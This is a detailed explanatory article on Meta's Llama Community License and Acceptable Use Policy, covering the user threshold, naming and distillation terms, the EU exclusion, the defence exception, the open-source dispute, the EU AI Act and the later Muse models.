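# The Llama Community License and Acceptable Use Policy

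## How the licence works: permissions, the 700-million-user threshold and naming duties

Meta released its Llama language models from July 2023 to April 2025 under the Llama Community License, which it wrote itself instead of using a standard software licence. Each version of the models came with a new edition of the licence. Anyone who meets its terms may download Llama for free, run it, modify it and build a business on it, but the largest companies must first ask Meta for permission. Since 2024, developers who build on Llama have also had to display its name. An attached Acceptable Use Policy lists prohibited uses.

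A Llama download is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts billions of these weights until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the finished weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. Many AI companies keep their weights private and let customers use the model only over the internet. A model is open-weight if the public can download its weights, whatever the licence allows. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) told developers that they could run the models in their own data centre, in the cloud or on a laptop, without sharing data with Meta. A licence is the owner's permission to do things that the owner's legal rights would otherwise prohibit, and the owner can attach conditions.

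Meta's first terms were much narrower. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, announced four models of 7 to 65 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights) under a noncommercial research licence. Academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society could apply, and Meta decided case by case, though someone soon leaked the weights. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said that take-up of even this research version had spurred the company to make Llama 2. That model came out on 18 July 2023 under a licence that allowed commercial use.

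### What Meta grants, and to whom

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) has seven short sections, and later editions keep the same structure. A person accepts it by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the licensed material. Someone who accepts on an employer's behalf binds the employer. The material includes the weights, the code for running and training the model, and the documentation, all of which Meta describes as proprietary.

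Section 1 allows the licensee to use, copy, distribute and modify Llama and make derivative works from it. The licence is royalty-free, so the licensee pays nothing, and non-exclusive, so Meta can grant the same rights to others. It is also worldwide, although Meta later used the Acceptable Use Policy to exclude European licensees from some models. Section 1 does not distinguish between commercial and non-commercial use, which opened Llama 2 to businesses.

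The licence is also non-transferable, so a redistributor cannot hand over its own rights. It must supply a copy of the agreement, and the recipient accepts Meta's terms directly by using the model. Each copy of the model must include a text file named "Notice" with one line that identifies the licence and Meta's copyright. The same section requires licensees to comply with the law and the Acceptable Use Policy.

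Licensees own the modifications they make, while Meta keeps its rights in the original model. A bank that fine-tunes Llama on its own records therefore owns its changes and does not have to publish the altered weights. In this respect the terms are more generous to business than "share-alike" software licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified program to release their changes.

The remaining sections mostly protect Meta. Meta gives no warranty and excludes liability for lost profits and indirect damage. Licensees must indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. A licensee who sues Meta, or anyone else, claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe the licensee's own intellectual property loses the licence on the day of filing. A newspaper publisher that uses Llama would therefore lose its licence if it brought such a claim over its articles.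 Meta may terminate the agreement for any breach, and disputes go to the California courts under California law.

### Who has to ask first

Section 2 drew the most comment in 2023. A company with more than 700 million monthly active users has no rights under the agreement unless Meta expressly grants them. Meta decides "in its sole discretion", so it can refuse or charge a fee.

The count covers all products and services of the licensee and its affiliates, whether or not they involve AI. A twenty-person laboratory inside a large internet group must therefore count the whole group's users. Meta did not define "affiliate" or "monthly active user" in the agreement. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives only examples of the latter: people who access an internet service, and the monthly users or customers of software or hardware devices. The count therefore includes phone makers' customers as well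 as social networks' users. It is unclear whether a person who uses two of a company's apps counts once or twice.

The 700-million threshold applies to a company's monthly users in the calendar month before Meta released each version, which was June 2023 for Llama 2 and March 2024 for Llama 3. A company with 650 million monthly users in June 2023 and 800 million in March 2024 may use Llama 2 without asking Meta for permission, even after it passes 700 million, but it needs permission to use Llama 3. A company that had 800 million users in June 2023 and then lost half of them still needs permission to use Llama 2.

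Under the wording of Section 2, a company that grows past 700 million users does not have to talk to Meta about a version it already has the right to use. Some summaries wrongly treat the threshold as a continuing test, as if a company would lose its licence on passing it. Zuckerberg has described it that way himself. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he paraphrased the licence as "if you reach 700 million people, you have to come talk to us". The mistake matters little for a company that always wants the newest model, because Meta issued six versions in under 21 months and users are counted again for each one.

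The one exemption from Section 2 covers any company, whatever its size, that receives Llama from a licensee as part of a finished product for end users. A giant retailer, for example, can buy a Llama-based customer-service program from a small vendor without approaching Meta.

Journalists quickly worked out which companies the clause caught. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, named three social media rivals. Snapchat had reached 750 million monthly users earlier in the year, a forecaster expected TikTok to have 834.3 million in 2023, and WeChat had passed 700 million in 2016. Daring Fireball's *Facebook Releases Llama 2* (2023) added Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Telegram, which had just passed 800 million; Twitter was small enough to use the model freely. None of these figures is for June 2023, the month that matters under the clause,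 which makes some difference for Snapchat because it was close to the threshold.

Most commentators saw the clause as a measure against competitors. Rajesh Kandaswamy, an analyst at Gartner, told Robison that it seemed designed to stop large technology rivals from benefiting from Meta's work. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the AI platform Hugging Face, guessed that Meta had studied the competition and wanted some control over who used the model. Andrew Cornwall of Forrester read the clause as a way to secure cooperation from partners "too big to sue or buy".

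Zuckerberg explained the 700-million-user threshold on Meta's earnings call of 26 July 2023, eight days after the release. He said it was for the largest companies, specifically those with public cloud services, and argued that if Microsoft, Amazon or Google were going to resell access to Llama, Meta should get part of the revenue (Meta, 2023). He expected no large sums in the near term, and Susan Li, the finance chief, added that investors should not expect a separate line of enterprise revenue. A court filing in a copyright case against Meta, made public in March 2025, showed that the company did take a share of revenue from firms that host Llama, but did not identify them, according to The Daily Star's *Meta’s Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals*.

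The cloud explanation is credible, but if Meta had wanted only a share of resale income, it could have written a term about reselling. Instead it based the clause on the number of users, which covers Snapchat and Telegram even though they don't rent out cloud computers, and lets a specialist hosting firm with few users resell Llama without a special arrangement. Zuckerberg told Patel in 2025 that Apple was also among the companies that should come and talk to Meta. Meta probably wanted both the revenue and some say over what its biggest rivals did with the model.

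### Labels and names

Builders on Llama 2 had to keep the notice file with each copy, but they did not have to mention Llama on the product itself. Meta added two duties with Llama 3, released on 18 April 2024.

The first naming duty applied to anyone who distributed Llama 3, a derivative of it, or a product or service that used either. They had to "prominently display" the words "Built with Meta Llama 3" on a related website, in the user interface, in a blog post, on an "about" page or in the documentation.

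The second duty required anyone who used Llama 3 to create, train, fine-tune or otherwise improve an AI model, and then distributed that model or made it available, to put "Llama 3" at the start of its name. A hospital that fine-tuned Llama 3 and wanted to publish the result as "WardNotes" would have had to call it something like "Llama 3 WardNotes". If the hospital kept the model to itself, it could use any name. Because "Llama" is Meta's brand, Meta also had to grant a trademark licence, which covers the word only as far as the naming duty requires. Any goodwill from using the name belongs to Meta.

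Three months later, on 23 July 2024, Meta revised both duties for Llama 3.1. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell marked every change between the two agreements in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*. The label became "Built with Llama", and the required name became "Llama", without a version number. Meta also removed its name from before "Llama" throughout. Mitchell thought this might be an attempt to make the project look more like a community's and less like a vendor's.

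He also noted that Meta had tightened the wording on what triggers the duties. The Llama 3 text required the label on a product or service that "uses" the model, while the text in Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* requires it on one that "contains" the model. Read literally, the change exempts some builders. For example, a travel website that sends its customers' questions to a Llama model on another firm's servers uses Llama but may not contain it. But Meta's FAQ applies the duty to any product "built on" Llama, and one of its examples is an existing service that gains new features built with Llama 3.2, so a cautious builder would show the label.

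The same FAQ shows how prominent Meta expects a mention to be. It can appear in the first few sentences of an "about" page or in the title, subtitle or opening of a blog post, but a footnote or the last page of a four-page article is not prominent enough.

Patel asked Zuckerberg whether these terms should be lighter, since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models under the MIT licence, a short standard text with very few conditions. Zuckerberg did not find them onerous. He said complaints had come more from "open-source purists" than from companies, and that Meta would reconsider if the licence began to put people off Llama. In 2026 Meta released a newer model, Muse Glimmer, under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed as an improvement on the "janky" Llama terms.

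### Training other models on Llama's outputs

The largest change between the editions concerns what developers may do with the text Llama produces. A developer can put thousands of questions to a strong model and train a second model on the answers. Engineers call these answers synthetic data, and they call the process distillation when a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Generating synthetic data is often far cheaper than collecting human writing, and it can also help a competitor catch up.

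The Llama 2 licence barred licensees from using the model or its outputs to "improve any other large language model", except Llama 2 itself and its derivatives. Read strictly, the ban stopped a developer from using Llama 2's answers to improve even Llama 3. Meta kept the ban in the Llama 3 licence, which made the new naming duty oddly narrow. Since licensees could not improve other large language models, the duty applied only to descendants of Llama 3 and to other kinds of AI model.

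The scope of the old ban is open to some dispute. Meta says in its FAQ that the ban covers training any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise", but the agreements mention only large language models. A developer who had Llama 2 write captions for photographs, then used them to train an image classifier, would breach the ban as Meta describes it but not as the agreements word it. The wording ought to prevail, because the agreement is the contract.

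Mitchell found that the Llama 3.1 licence deleted the whole subsection containing the ban. Meta announced the change on the day of release, and the model's documentation lists synthetic data and distillation among its intended uses. The change made commercial sense at that point because Llama 3.1 included a model with 405 billion parameters, which Meta admitted was a challenge for the average developer to run. Such a model is much more useful to outsiders if they can use it to train smaller ones. Zuckerberg made the same case to Patel a year later, when he estimated that distillation could keep 90 or 95% of a model's intelligence at a tenth of the size.

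In exchange, Meta extended the naming duty to models that developers train on Llama's outputs. Meta gives the example of a developer who generates a synthetic dataset with the 405-billion-parameter model and uses it to train a new model. The new model might contain none of Llama's weights, so it does not need the "Built with Llama" label, but its name must begin with "Llama" if the developer releases it.

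The naming duty is broad because Meta set no minimum share. A developer who drew 1% of its training data from Llama would have to put "Llama" first in its model's name, just like one who drew all of it from Llama. Zuckerberg recommended distilling from several model families at once, but if a second company had adopted the same rule, a developer using both companies' models could not have obeyed both, since only one name can come first.

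Each edition of the licence governs only its own version of Llama, so the revision did not change the terms for older models. Meta still prohibits using the outputs of Llama 2 and Llama 3 to train other models.

### The commercial terms by version

Meta did not change these terms after July 2024. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) repeat the commercial wording of Llama 3.1 with new version numbers. The heading of the Llama 4 agreement gives an "effective date" of 5 April 2025, but Section 2 refers to a "release date" that appears nowhere else in the agreement; presumably Meta meant the same day. All six editions require redistributors to supply the agreement and the notice file.

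| Version | Date of licence | Month for the count (over 700 million users) | Label on products | Start of a derived model's name | Outputs used to improve other language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | June 2023 | None | No rule | Forbidden |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | March 2024 | "Built with Meta Llama 3" | "Llama 3" | Forbidden |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | June 2024 | "Built with Llama" | "Llama" | Allowed; name must start with "Llama" if released |
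| Llama 3.2 | 25 September 2024 | August 2024 | "Built with Llama" | "Llama" | As for 3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 December 2024 | November 2024 | "Built with Llama" | "Llama" | As for 3.1 |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | March 2025 | "Built with Llama" | "Llama" | As for 3.1 |

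## What the Acceptable Use Policy forbids, and whom it excludes

Two months after its last change to the commercial terms, Meta rewrote parts of the Acceptable Use Policy. Section 1 of the licence requires licensees to "adhere to" the policy and incorporates it by reference, so it is part of the contract even though it sits on a separate web page. Anyone who uses Llama for a prohibited purpose therefore breaches the licence. If Meta terminates the agreement over the breach, the licensee must stop using the model and delete it. Licensees also promise not to "allow others to use" Llama in these ways, so a company that offers a Llama chatbot to the public has to consider how its customers use it.

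### Edits after the download

Each policy gives a web address for its "most recent copy", which suggests that Meta expected to make changes. Meta can edit that page at any time, but the licence has no clause on amendments. Meta did not reserve a right to alter the policy, promise to notify licensees or state that continued use counts as acceptance. The *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy* also comes as a file alongside the weights, so a developer who saved both in September 2024 has a fixed text that refers to a possibly newer one online.

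Suppose Meta added a ban on political campaigning to that page. A consultancy already using Llama 3.2 to write campaign letters could argue that it had agreed to the policy as it stood before the change, and that one party to a contract cannot add duties for the other on its own. Meta could answer that the consultancy had accepted a policy that gave the location of the latest copy. The consultancy probably has the better case, because companies that want the power to change their terms usually write it into them, but the documents do not settle the point. Someone who accepted the licence the day after the edit would have agreed to the ban, so two people could hold identical copies of a model under different rules.

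The problem seems to have been mostly theoretical so far. Meta has edited its pages, and its live copy of the Llama 3.2 licence gives a different address for the policy from the copy on Hugging Face. But Meta writes a separate policy for each version, and it has not added the prohibitions it introduced with Llama 3.2 to the older *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, even though that policy also has a new address.

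### The prohibited uses

The longest part of the policy forbids uses that break the law or violate other people's rights. It lists terrorism, child exploitation, human trafficking, sexual solicitation and "any other criminal activity". It also forbids harassment, unlicensed legal or medical practice, misuse of personal information, infringement of third parties' rights, malicious software, and discrimination in jobs, credit or housing.

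Meta also prohibits activities that risk death or bodily harm. The policy lists military uses and warfare, nuclear industries, espionage, and anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for military technology. It also lists guns, illegal weapons, illegal drugs, self-harm, incitement to violence, and the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technology and heavy machinery.

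The rules on deception forbid fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam, impersonation, fake reviews and presenting Llama's output as human work. Licensees must also tell end users about any known dangers of their AI system, though Meta does not define a "known danger".

The scope of some of these bans is unclear. An army clerk who uses Llama to summarise leave requests is making military use of it without endangering anyone, and could argue that the policy bans only activities that present a risk of death or injury. Meta seems to read the list more strictly. Its FAQ gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage Burlington's grid. Meta calls this prohibited without considering whether the particular task could hurt anyone, though the company may still use Llama for work unrelated to operating the grid.

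Much of what the policy forbids is already illegal. A gang that uses Llama to write fraudulent emails commits a crime whatever the licence says, and the policy only gives Meta another ground for ending the gang's licence. The ban on using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, however, is Meta's own rule. An electric company could follow every safety regulation, hold every government certificate and still breach it. A columnist who passes off a Llama-generated article as her own also breaches the policy, though in most places she breaks no law. Such restrictions are normal in the industry. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that developers of large general-purpose models choose for themselves which dangerous uses to prohibit.

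### What changed with Llama 3.2

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* contains the same prohibitions as the policies for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, apart from the model names and some muddled numbering. Every substantive change came with Llama 3.2, and Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* includes the new text. Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* and *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) repeat it with new version numbers.

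| Subject | Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 | Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | No specific rule | No circumventing or removing them, and no enabling of functions that Meta disabled |
| Third-party tools | No specific rule | No interacting with tools designed for unlawful or harmful ends, and no linking their outputs to Meta or Llama |
| Biological and chemical weapons | General bans on crime and illegal weapons | The same bans, plus a reference to two US statutes |
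| Personal information | No handling of sensitive data without the "rights and consents" the law requires | No handling of private or sensitive data, including identity, unless the licensee has lawfully obtained the right |
| Multimodal models in the EU | No exclusion | No rights for people domiciled or companies based there |

The rule that matters most for developers is the one against removing safety measures. Meta trains the chat versions of Llama to be safe as well as helpful, and people with the weights can try to undo that training by fine-tuning. Since Llama 3.2, a developer who deliberately removes the safeguards breaches the policy even if no harm follows. Earlier policies had no specific rule against this, although they did forbid using the result to commit a crime. The current rule has no exception for research, so a laboratory that removes the safeguards to test how easily it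 can be done needs Meta's permission. In its FAQ, Meta invites researchers with a prohibited use to write in, and it decides case by case.

The rule on third-party tools could also prohibit lawful work. With a client's consent, a security firm might connect Llama to attack software to test the client's network. The firm commits no crime, but the software may well be designed for "harmful conduct".

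The other two changes to the prohibitions are smaller. The weapons statutes add little to the existing bans. Meta probably added "identity" to the privacy clause because Llama 3.2 was the first version with models that accept images, and users might ask such a model to name a person in a photograph.

### The European exclusion

At the end of the Llama 3.2 policy, Meta denies individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there any right to use, copy, modify or distribute its multimodal models, which handle images or other media as well as text. Section 1 of the licence still describes the grant as "worldwide", so a European company that reads only the licence will miss the exclusion.

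End users of a finished product are exempt. A company in Paris may not build a photo-captioning service on Llama 3.2, but a company in Texas may build one and sell it in Paris, where customers may use it.

The clause excludes companies whose principal place of business is in the EU, and the FAQ applies this test to several cases. A US company may have developers in its Berlin office work on the multimodal models, but those developers may not use the models for their own projects if they are domiciled in the EU. The non-EU subsidiary of a European group may build with the models, but its European affiliates may not take part in the development or distribution. The clause covers only the EU, so a company based in Norway or Switzerland keeps its rights. It is less clear whether the clause covers public universities, because the policy uses the word "company" where the licence elsewhere uses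 the broader word "entity".

At first, the EU exclusion applied only to the two Llama 3.2 vision models, of 11 and 90 billion parameters, and the smaller text-only models remained available. *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, by the blogger Nils Durner, reports a notice on Hugging Face that Meta had disallowed access to the vision models in the EU. Meta kept the clause in its policy for Llama 3.3, which handles only text, and this confused some people. When the user ptrdvn asked about it on Hugging Face in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, Meta's account replied that the restriction applied only to multimodal models.

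With Llama 4 the same words exclude European developers from the whole version, because Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct* describes all the Llama 4 models as "natively multimodal". A Munich publisher that needs only text summaries still has no right to run Llama 4, even a version that someone else has fine-tuned, because the exclusion depends on what the model can do and not on how the developer uses it. The newest Llama the publisher can build on is Llama 3.3, from December 2024. It could perhaps pay an American firm for access to a hosted copy of Llama 4, but it is doubtful that Meta would regard it as an end user if it built its own product on that service.

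Meta announced in July 2024, before Llama 3.2 came out, that it would not release its multimodal Llama model in the EU. Its spokesperson Kate McLaughlin blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to RightsTech's *Meta won’t release its multimodal Llama AI model in the EU* (2024), and her statement named no particular law. The decision kept European companies from using a model that Meta was otherwise offering for anyone to download.

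The exemption for end users makes it harder to accept that European rules made these models too risky to offer to Europeans. Companies from elsewhere may still sell products built on the models in Europe and deal with the regulators themselves. If the rules were the reason, one would expect Meta to keep those products out as well. Meta may have been worried about its own legal position as a supplier, which would be a coherent commercial reason. But the clause has little to do with acceptable use, since it excludes a European company however well that company behaves.

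### The exception for defence agencies

On 4 November 2024 Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that Meta was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. The partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to synthesise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster, while Scale AI was fine-tuning it for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Later that month The Intercept (2024) reported on marketing that presented Llama as a convenient tool for planning airstrikes.

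Deccan Herald reported that, according to a Meta spokesperson, the company would also share Llama with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In September 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, extended the offer to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and EU institutions in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*. Kaplan said Meta would consider adding more countries "in consultation with the US government".

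Meta never deleted the military ban, though some reports described it in the past tense. The same words appear in the Llama 3.3 policy, which Meta issued a month after Clegg's announcement, and in the Llama 4 policy. The ban still applies to everyone who lacks Meta's permission.

Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, wrote in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024) that the decision appeared to violate Meta's own policy. It probably wasn't a legal violation, because the policy limits what licensees may do, not what Meta may permit. An owner is generally free to let one licensee do what it forbids others to do, as Meta already did with the user threshold.

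There is a reasonable case for a ban that Meta can waive selectively. An absolute ban would have stopped Oracle's maintenance work, and having no ban would have given every army in the world the same rights as the US Army. Clegg argued that widely used open models would become a global standard, as Linux and Android did, and that it was in democracies' interest for that standard to be American rather than Chinese. Kaplan added that agencies can run Llama on their own classified systems without passing sensitive data to an outside AI provider.

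The policy justifies the ban by the danger of the activity, but planning a military operation is no less dangerous when an approved agency does it. Meta changed its mind about who may do it. Clegg and Kaplan both wrote that countries should use AI ethically and in line with international law, but neither published the terms of the permission or explained how Meta selects countries. Poland, for example, belongs to both NATO and the EU but is not on Kaplan's list, so its defence ministry presumably has to ask for permission.

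Meta also had its own interests. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, read Clegg's post as an attempt to present Meta's version of open source as the correct one. Deccan Herald cited two people with knowledge of the company who said executives feared harsh regulation of open models. Those fears had grown the week before, when Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had used Llama. Meyer doubted that Meta could have assembled so many partners in the few days after that report. Even so, a company that wanted Washington's goodwill had good reason to waive this ban, and outsiders cannot tell how much weight Meta gave to safety.

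Assaad's other main objection is weaker. She warned that people who use Facebook or WhatsApp might be unknowingly contributing to military programmes, because AI companies often train models on what their users type. She also said that Meta had not been transparent about its training data, so her objection is a suspicion about how Meta makes its models. It would apply equally if Meta had kept the military ban for everyone and sold the models only to advertisers.

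The extension to allies is also hard to reconcile with the European exclusion. Kaplan offered Llama to France, Germany, Italy and the EU institutions five months after Meta had withheld every Llama 4 model from companies based in the EU. He did not say which versions the offer covered. If it includes Llama 4, a French defence agency is allowed to use a model that Meta withholds from a French company making hospital software.

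## Whether Llama is open source, and what Meta did next

When Clegg offered Llama to the US military, he called it open source, as Meta had since Llama 2. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that reviews software licences, disputed that description in 2023 and still does. Nobody owns the term as a trademark, so OSI cannot stop Meta from using it, but many programmers treat OSI's list of criteria, the Open Source Definition, as the standard meaning. The question has also had some legal importance since August 2025, because EU law eases certain duties for developers of open-source models.

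### Llama against the Open Source Definition

To count as open source, a licence must satisfy all ten points of the Open Source Definition, which dates from 1998. Point 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups. Point 6 forbids restrictions on fields of endeavour, so a licence may not rule out uses such as business or genetic research. The Open Source Initiative applied both points to Llama 2 in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* and accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

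The user threshold fails point 5 because it withholds rights from companies based on their size. OSI understated this when it described the threshold as a limit on commercial use for some users, since a company above it has no rights under the agreement, even for research. The clause affects only a handful of companies, but point 5 has no exception for small groups. Meta's motive doesn't matter either. OSI did not question Meta's wish to hold back competitors, but said that doing so means the licence is not open source.

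The prohibited uses fail point 6, which requires a license to leave every field open. OSI supports this rule because nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. Linux kernel developers did not have to foresee its use in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets. OSI said Meta's bans on critical infrastructure and controlled substances could block valuable work. A hospital pharmacist who uses Llama to track morphine stocks, for instance, is working with a controlled substance.

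OSI objects even to the rule that licensees must obey the law, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust. The objection has some force, since Meta can end a licence over a breach of any law, even an unjust one. For example, exiles who use Llama to translate banned news reports for readers at home may be breaking their home country's law, and therefore Meta's terms.

OSI addressed the European exclusion in a later post, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. The exclusion fails point 5 because it denies rights to people according to where they live. It covers only multimodal models, so the text-only Llama 3.3 fails on the threshold and the prohibited uses alone. The post contains two errors, neither of which affects the conclusion that the licence is not open source. OSI overstated the exclusion when it wrote that the newer licences exclude "any persons in the European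 Union from using the model". It also wrote that all the earlier restrictions remained, although Meta had already dropped its ban on training other language models on Llama's outputs.

The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control over their software, reached the same conclusion about the Llama 3.1 licence. The foundation judges licences by four freedoms. It found that the licence does not grant basic rights, starting with the freedom to run a program for any purpose (Freedom 0), and OSI endorsed that finding. The two organisations have argued about philosophy for decades, but their criteria overlap so much that the foundation's verdict adds little to OSI's.

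### The separate test for AI systems

Both verdicts concern the licence. Whether an AI system is open source also depends on what its developer publishes. For an ordinary program, the developer must publish the source code, the text that programmers edit. A language model has no single equivalent, because its behaviour comes from weights that a computer adjusted by running training code on a huge collection of data. In 2023 OSI was unsure whether the term "open source" could apply to a language model, and it held a series of events to work out a definition.

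OSI published the result, the Open Source AI Definition, in October 2024. It requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must release the weights and the complete code for preparing the data, training the model and running it. The developer can keep the training data private but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must explain where the data came from, how the developer selected it, and where others can get the parts that are public or for sale.

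Llama falls short on data and code as well as on permissions. Meta described the training data for Llama 3 as about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from publicly available sources, which is too little detail for anyone to build an equivalent model. Meta has also not published everything it used to filter the data and train the models. If Meta deleted the user threshold and the Acceptable Use Policy, the licence would be much closer to the Open Source Definition, but Llama would still fail the AI definition.

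Some free-software developers think OSI's AI definition is too weak because it lets companies keep their training data secret. They argue that this data is equivalent to a program's source code, and that nobody can fully study a model without it. For example, a doctor who wants to know whether a diagnostic model learned from faulty records has to see the records. OSI replies that developers cannot lawfully publish some data, such as patient files, and that a stricter rule would exclude useful systems that are otherwise open. The comparison with source code is also imperfect, because a developer can change a model a great deal by fine-tuning its weights but cannot easily alter a finished program without its source. Still, the critics have a point that secret data limits study, which is one of the freedoms the definition promises.

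OSI handled this criticism badly. It wrote that "a couple of individuals" had mixed up their complaints about the AI definition with Meta's misuse of the term "open source", and accused them of supporting Meta's "open washing" (marketing a restricted product as open). Someone who wants developers to publish their training data has even more reason than OSI to reject Meta's label. But OSI was right that its dispute with Meta began before the AI definition existed and does not depend on it.

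### Meta's defence of the label

Zuckerberg made the company's main case in an open letter on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1. He compared Llama to Linux, which began behind the closed versions of Unix and overtook them as more developers worked on it. He argued that organisations want to train models on their own data without handing it to a supplier, and do not want to depend on a company that can change its model or its prices. When OSI published the AI definition three months later, a Meta spokesperson replied that there is no single definition of open-source AI and that the older ones do not capture the complexity of current models. The spokesperson also said the restrictions help keep people safe.

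This argument is stronger than OSI's posts suggest. Nearly everyone who might want Llama can run it, modify it, and build and sell products with it, without paying Meta or publishing their changes. Most of the companies that the threshold excludes could afford to train their own model. A small software firm gets almost everything from Llama that it would get from an open-source program, and it might reasonably ask why limits on Apple or TikTok should decide whether Llama is called open source.

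OSI replies that open source lets people decide how to use a technology "without the need to engage with another party". Under Meta's terms, an electric company that wants help with its grid has to write to Meta and wait for a decision. The threshold can also affect small firms indirectly. If Google bought a start-up whose product runs on Llama, Google would still have no rights of its own in the model, so it might offer less for the company.

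Meta is right that a software definition cannot settle what developers should publish about training data, but the terms OSI objects to are not specific to AI. A spreadsheet program whose license included a user threshold or a ban on military use would not be called open source either. The safety argument might justify the bans on certain uses, but it does not explain the threshold. Meta could have accurately called Llama "open-weight" without denying any of its benefits.

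### What the label is worth under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, including companies that develop large language models and supply them in the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, releasing a model as open source can exempt its provider from three of these duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, preparing documentation for companies that build on the model, and, if the provider is based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. The provider must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

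The Act requires a "free and open-source licence" but does not refer to OSI's definitions. The European Commission explained its own reading in July 2025, in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Among the terms that disqualify a licence, the European Commission (2025) lists "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds", such as a duty to obtain another licence above a certain number of monthly active users. The Commission does not name Meta, but Section 2 of the Llama licence contains almost exactly this term. The Commission also treats a demand for payment above a certain scale as monetisation, which separately rules out the exemption.

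The Commission is more lenient than OSI about prohibited uses. It allows a licence to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the limits are proportionate and rest on "objective, non-discriminatory criteria". Meta's ban on illegal weapons would probably pass. Its military ban is harder to defend, because Meta waives it for countries it selects without publishing its criteria. The European exclusion would fail for the models it covers, because the Commission takes access to mean that anyone interested has the right to obtain the model.

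These guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply for Llama, because that deadline applies to models that were already on the EU market before August 2025, and Meta released its last Llama model in April 2025.

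The wording of the licence does not affect whether the largest Llama 3.1 model qualifies for the exemption, because the exemption excludes models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Engineers commonly estimate that number as six times the parameters times the training tokens. With 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is about 3.6 × 10^25 operations for the 405-billion-parameter model and about 6.3 × 10^24 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller model is under the limit, so Meta could lose the exemption for it because of the licence's user threshold.

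The European exclusion probably does not help Meta avoid these duties either. *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that a developer can remain responsible for its model when a company outside the EU builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. Responsibility passes to the other company only if the developer has "clearly excluded such use". Meta's policy does nearly the opposite by expressly letting Europeans use finished products built on its multimodal models.

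The exemption is worth fairly little to a company as large as Meta, which can afford to write two sets of documents and already has offices in the EU, but it matters more to small developers. The open source label has helped Meta mostly by attracting programmers and supporting its arguments against regulating open models.

### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model in its next family, without the weights, and limited outside developers to a private preview for selected partners. Fortune (2026) called this approach even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, though Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions. Four months later Meta returned to open weights, in a US market that Fortune (2026) described as increasingly dominated by closed models.

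The first open release was Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 10 August. Hugging Face's announcement, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), called it open source. The label fits better than it did for Llama, because Muse Glimmer uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which OSI has approved. Apache 2.0 has no user threshold, no list of prohibited uses and no European exclusion. The Munich publisher that may not run Llama 4 may build on Muse Glimmer, even though the model handles images. A hospital that fine-tunes it can publish the result under any name, as long as it keeps the legal notices and marks the files it changed. Apache 2.0 withdraws the patent licence from anyone who brings a patent claim against the licensed work, but it doesn't penalise other lawsuits, so a newspaper could sue Meta over its articles and keep using the model.

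Meta did not publish Muse Glimmer's training data. OSI's Open Source AI Definition allows this only if the developer supplies a detailed account of the data and the complete training code. So although Muse Glimmer has an open-source licence, it may not be an open-source AI system under that definition.

On 15 October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the new Muse Model License as having "limited commercial terms", under which many developers pay nothing. Meta calls the model open-weight in that announcement and never calls it "open source", which is the sort of correction OSI had been asking for since 2023.

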